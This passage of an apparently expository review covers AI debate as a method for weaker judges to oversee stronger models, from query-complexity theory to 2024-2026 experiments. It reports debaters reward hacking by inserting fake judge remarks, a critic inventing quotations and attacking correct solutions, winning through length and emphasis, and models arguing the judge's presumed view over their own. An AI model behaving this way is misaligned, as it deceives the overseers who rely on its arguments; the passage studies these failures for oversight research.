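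Suppose Alice claims that reviewers would find no serious flaw in any of a million studies, but exactly one of them has a flaw they would find. A verifier that sends 100 random studies to reviewers misses the flawed one 99.99% of the time. Nothing Alice says can make up for this, because she could say the same if all the studies were good. If her opponent, Bob, can find the flawed study, he only has to name it, and the verifier can ask the reviewers about that one study instead of searching through a million. Bob loses if he names a good study.

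*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that one prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold with some wrong answers. Suppose changing any 1% of the answers about the million studies would not affect the conclusion. To defend a false conclusion, Alice has to misreport more than 1% of the answers. If the verifier checks 690 answers at random, the chance that it misses all the false ones is below 1 in 1,000. The number of checks needed depends on how many wrong answers the conclusion can withstand and on how certain the verifier wants to be, but not on the number of studies. The rest of the calculation involves no human judgement, so Alice can prove it with the older methods.

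Irving's proposal for systematic error accepts only arguments that tolerate some wrong answers. Such arguments may not need an opponent, unless Alice has to choose her sub-claims as she goes along. This weakens the case for a second debater when there is systematic error, which is where that case might seem strongest.

### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. Let f be a yes-or-no function of n bits. Both debaters know the input and take turns for a fixed number of rounds. A deterministic verifier then reads individual bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on those it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the verifier must read for the correct side to always be able to win. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward this number.

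For example, suppose f computes whether an odd number of 1,024 bits are 1s. Without debaters, the verifier would have to read all 1,024. A circuit of 1,023 gates, each combining two bits into one, can calculate the answer. If Alice writes out this calculation and Bob points to an error, as in the protocol described earlier, the verifier reads 10 bits to find the gate and three to check it, or 13 in total.

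In general, DQC(f) is at most log₂(s) + 3 for a circuit of s gates, so a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, needs at most 43 bits. A verifier that reads only 10 bits can look at no more than 1,023 different places across all its possible paths. It would therefore always ignore at least one of the 1,024 input bits, although each can change the answer, so the DQC in this example is at least 11. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a verifier that makes random choices can't do much better.

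Their main theorem states that the functions whose DQC grows no faster than a multiple of log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with "advice", a text of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The proof has two directions:

- Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate with a verifier circuit of polynomial size. The same method then works for that circuit's calculation. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a multiple of log n, so the new verifier reads few enough bits.
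- A verifier that reads only a·log n bits, for some fixed number a, can look at fewer than nᵃ different places in total. The debaters can skip the rounds it never looks at, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything it might do. The advice supplies this table.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however hard it is to answer. That figure leaves out the constant factor. If the question has n = 2²⁰ bits (about a million) and the verifier's circuit has n³ gates, the bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits.

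In ordinary text, 63 bits are about eight characters, too few for anyone to judge an argument. They are enough for the verifier because each bit has a fixed meaning, such as "gate 512 outputs 1". For a person, the equivalent of a bit might be the sentence "Step 512 finds no serious flaw in the study." The theorem gives the number of such statements the judge must look at, but not the time he needs to understand them. He might have to spend an afternoon reading the study to check this one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Even if a judge has to rule on only one comma, he may have to read much of the contract to see what it changes.

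The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the verifier's circuit, because Alice has to write out its calculation. Nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. If Alice predicts that the judge will find a study convincing, Bob can't point to a gate where her prediction goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how many queries the judge needs when the debaters can't see how the verifier works, and when the protocol includes questions about human values.

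## What experiments show about judges' verdicts

The theorems on debate assume a judge whose behaviour follows a known rule. Experiments with debates in ordinary language use a person or a language model as the judge, and most compare the verdicts with answers the experimenters already know. The debaters are usually models more capable than the judge. People and models have reacted differently to the same debates, so a result for one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

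### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues published the newest of these experiments in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true statement and one plausible false one, on ten scientific and technical topics such as mirror life and nuclear fusion. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning such flights, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because the technology was not viable.

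Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each defended an assigned statement for three rounds, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

For comparison, other participants took part in a consultancy, in which the experimenters assigned the model the false statement half the time. Participants picked a statement before and after the exchange, and each saw only one debate or consultancy. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of people:

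| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen a little on any second attempt. How often judges changed their answers is better evidence because it depends less on their starting accuracy. After a debate, 35% of judges who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant was about as likely to talk a judge out of a right answer as out of a wrong one.

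Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. It raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

These two groups are too small to show that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy. Their final accuracies differ by 9 percentage points, and by a simple test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Another 232 participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with models. When their answers from before the discussion are included, accuracy among 324 readers rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The true benefit of reading a debate is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

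Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Carro and colleagues also formed 72 artificial groups of three from participants who had read the same debate, and a majority vote was right in 62.5% of them. If three readers are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. The observed result is consistent with independent errors, but 72 groups are too few to rule out many shared errors.

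The same debates helped model judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models barely changed or improved slightly. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the models had already learned the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information.

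### A critic during training

Verdicts used as the reward for training a model have to stay accurate after the debaters have learned what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with the mathematics debates described earlier, in which a weaker model judges Alice's solution after reading Bob's criticism. In the comparison case, the judge reads only Alice's solution. This is simpler than consultancy because Alice can't answer questions or add to her case.

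The judge gives eight verdicts on each transcript, and each debater's reward is the share of verdicts in their favour. If six verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The training never uses the correct answers, which serve only to measure the result.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training her directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The estimated probability that her peak is higher with Bob than without him is 99.87%, but this is too high because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

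A larger difference appeared after Alice's accuracy peaked. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking). This matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

When trained alone, Alice learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop the same habits when she trained against Bob.

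The training made Alice's answers more accurate, but Bob's criticism was still often misleading. Although he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, the reward trained him to attack them anyway. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the judge was weakened, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution.

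In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob according to the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for that alone, but he improved only slowly when he also had to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge either was too inconsistent to learn from or too rarely changed its verdict.

They also matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Both improved early, then levelled off after about 40% of the training. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. This is one training setup in mathematics, though. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, according to Kenton and colleagues.

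### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when criticism helps a judge that can already see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. Alice proposes an answer, and Bob says whether he agrees. Both then make two rounds of simultaneous statements, and a weaker model decides whether Alice's answer is correct.

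This debate is not a zero-sum game, because both debaters win if they correctly agree. In the consultancy version, Alice is the only debater and defends the answer she chose. Elasky and colleagues score the judge from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. A judge who accepts every answer therefore scores poorly even if most are correct.

They tested five pairs of models. For each pair, they also examined some of the judge's correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself:

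| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checks for itself: consultancy | Judge checks for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

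Debate made a clear difference for three of the five pairs. In those three, Bob was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what Bob said. In the other two, Bob was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge tended to summarise Bob's opinion instead of testing it. Bob's advantage and the judge's checking occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also a small sample for a general rule.

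The benefit of debate depends heavily on how well the judge does without it. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with a model as large as the debaters, the benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with debate stayed at about 84, while the score with consultancy rose from 69 to about 81. With the original judge, simpler instructions also reduced the benefit, to 7.3 points.

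Almost all of the improvement came from Bob's opening opinion. For the three pairs that benefited, removing the later statements made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In terms of the complexity results, these judges gained from a two-move game, and further moves added no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that a third turn helped, but only when they had weakened the judge. The PSPACE theorem needs debates whose length grows with the problem, and neither experiment tests such debates.

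### Missing information and missing skill

Much of the older evidence comes from experiments in which the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Most use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around. Alice says it was short of fuel, and Bob says the crew mutinied. Alice then quotes a sentence where the engineer reports that the tanks are nearly empty. The judge could not have known about this sentence, but he understands it as soon as he reads it.

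In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument did not make human judges significantly more accurate on these questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges.

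Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many judges in the 2023 human consultancies reached the wrong verdict because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same passage can prevent this by quoting what the consultant left out.

When the passage is hidden from a judge, a single quotation can supply the information he needs, but a judge who lacks skill may be unable to use what he is shown. Suppose he can see all 40 lines of a proof, and Bob objects that line 14 divides by a number that might be zero. The objection helps the judge if he can check line 14, but if he can't follow the line even after Bob points it out, he can't tell whether the objection is true. Supervisors of very capable systems may often be in this position.

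Some evidence suggests that debate helps less when judges have the same information as the debaters. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had less of an advantage in the QuALITY experiments when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than assessing it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, with models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

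Elasky and colleagues later found that debate can help a judge who sees everything, if the critic knows better and the judge checks the criticism. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic can protect a weaker judge throughout training, which tests with untrained debaters could not have shown. But both studies used model judges that had some skill of their own. The mathematics judge, for example, could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself.

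Recent experiments with human judges have mostly tested judges who lack information. Participants in the October 2026 experiment lacked facts about unfamiliar topics and were told not to look anything up. Judges in Liu and colleagues' detective story experiment had not read the stories. The 2019 physics debates came closer to testing judges who lack skill, since the judges could read the whole problem. Free debate did not work reliably there.

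How much debate improves on consultancy also depends on who chooses the consultant's side. Suppose a judge believes whatever the consultant says, and the consultant knows the right answer 80% of the time. If the experimenter assigns sides at random, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses the side it thinks is right, the judge is right 80% of the time. Random assignment therefore makes consultancy look worse than it would with a consultant that tries to be right, but not necessarily worse than with one that tries to deceive.

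Elasky and colleagues let the consultant choose a side, whereas the 2026 experiment with human judges assigned sides. The three positive results from Elasky and colleagues are therefore harder to explain by a weak comparison. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows the risk of relying on a single adviser to assess claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Debate gave model judges steadier results than consultancy did. The judges improved more with a correct consultant than with debate, but they lost much of their accuracy when the consultant was wrong.

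### Persuasion as a rival explanation

A debater may win because its answer is true or because it argues better. Neither a high win rate nor a judge's report of being convinced shows which. One test is to give each side the same advantage in turn. For example, if longer arguments help the true side and the false side equally, the judge is responding to length.

Liu and colleagues did this in their detective debates by rewriting one side's arguments in one of four styles:

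- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's attention on information given early;
- fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case;
- jargon that makes a claim sound more expert;
- extra length.

On average, a style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. Switching the style from one side to the other therefore changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the experiment had too few participants to establish an effect for any single style.

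Two features of the design probably made the styles look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument while the participants read the rewritten one. Nobody could point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The first feature is partly realistic, though, because training also selects statements that move a judge.

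Even if both sides learn the same tricks, the effects may not cancel out. Preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of criticisms. Bob's criticisms became much longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the model judge favoured long texts. Alice could not offset this advantage because the two had different roles and Bob spoke last. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words solved this problem but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even at 150 words, he started using bold type and emphatic language.

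Model judges also follow the majority. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model discuss a debate in groups of three, 25.8% of the judges who alone held the right answer gave it up, while only 17.7% of those who alone held the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, 18.7% gave up the right answer and 25.8% corrected the wrong one. The difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance in groups of three, but it was clearer in groups of seven.

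There is also evidence that skill in debate helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. If it helped both equally, making both more skilled would not change the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they optimised debaters to be more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues, also in 2024, found the same after training debaters against each other. In both studies, however, the judge could not see the passage, so part of the skill may have been finding the right quotation. Accuracy also may not keep rising as debaters become more skilled, because the judge's own ability stays the same.

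In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested a different version of the claim that lying is hard. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated these questions before a weaker model judge, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite. The models won more often when they defended their own view.

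This supports the idea that it is easier to argue for what one believes. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the result does not show that true claims win. A debater that believes a falsehood would have the same advantage. Another model, GPT-5, compared the arguments in pairs and preferred those that went against the debater's own view, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-made arguments might therefore favour a different side from one who picks the more convincing answer.

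Before some debates, the experimenters told a model what kind of person the judge was supposed to be and let it choose a side. The description always suggested that the judge would disagree with the model. The models tended to choose the judge's presumed opinion over their own, even though they argued their own side better. A debater whose only goal was to win would behave this way.

### The tested protocols and the formal conditions

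The following table compares the rules of the five most detailed experiments with the conditions from game semantics.

| | Carro and colleagues (2026) | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Elasky and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | People; several models | One model, eight verdicts per debate | Five models | People | One model |
| Order of speaking | Simultaneous | Alice, Bob, sometimes Alice again | Alice's answer, Bob's opinion, then simultaneous | In turn | In turn or simultaneous |
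| Choice of statements | Assigned sides; both orders of presentation | Several samples for one turn | Sampled; debaters choose their sides | One side rewritten, then selected for effect | Default model settings |
| Length limit | 100 words per turn | 50, 100 or 150 words, except for Alice's solution | Fixed limit per statement | One style adds length | About 200 words per turn |
| End of debate | After three rounds | After two or three turns | After two rounds | After six turns | After three turns each |
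| Alternation | No | Yes | Only for the opening | Only without rewriting | In one of two formats |
| Determinism | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prefix-closure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without rewriting | Yes |
| Receptivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without rewriting | Yes |

None of these studies tests a formal condition on its own. They differ in their judges, tasks, models and measures as well as their rules, so comparing their results can't show the effect of any one condition. Debate helped human judges when the debaters spoke simultaneously, and it helped in training when they took turns. This suggests that debate can help without full alternation, though alternation may still make a difference.

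The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to testing alternation. The same models debated the same questions both simultaneously and in turns, and the second speaker had a significant advantage when they took turns. This may be because the second speaker hears one more argument and has the last word, but the formats also differed in how the models got their sides. In simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides and the judge saw the arguments in both orders, while in debates with turns, one model chose its side and the other took the remaining one.

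That difference could itself give the second speaker an advantage. Models tended to choose sides they did not believe in, and they argued less persuasively for those sides. If the model that chose also spoke first, and its opponent shared its beliefs, the second speaker would often be defending the view they both held, and could win more often even if speaking second did not help. A cleaner test would assign sides at random in both formats and change only whether the second speaker hears the first.

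There is even less evidence on determinism. Kenton and colleagues sampled several statements at the same position, so their debaters were not deterministic, but they did not train a deterministic pair for comparison. Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with noisier debates, but their best result was barely significant. A stronger test would run the same debates with one fixed seed and with many seeds, using arithmetic that gives reproducible results.

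Most experiments use live debates between language models, which automatically satisfy prefix-closure and receptivity, so they can't show what happens without these properties. The rewritten debates of Liu and colleagues are an exception. They resemble the transcript in which Alice changes "Alaska" to "Hawaii" after Bob has replied, because the opponent is answering an original text that the judge never sees. One could measure this effect by letting the opponent reply again to each rewritten argument and comparing the verdicts. Any reduction in the 8.6-point shift would show how much a live reply protects the judge.

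All five experiments also ended each debate after a set number of turns, so they provide no evidence about debates in which the judge decides when to stop or a debater resigns. Of the rules, the word limit on Bob's criticism made the clearest difference. Without it, he won almost every debate, even though the debaters still took turns, nothing was removed from the transcript, and either side could answer anything the other said.
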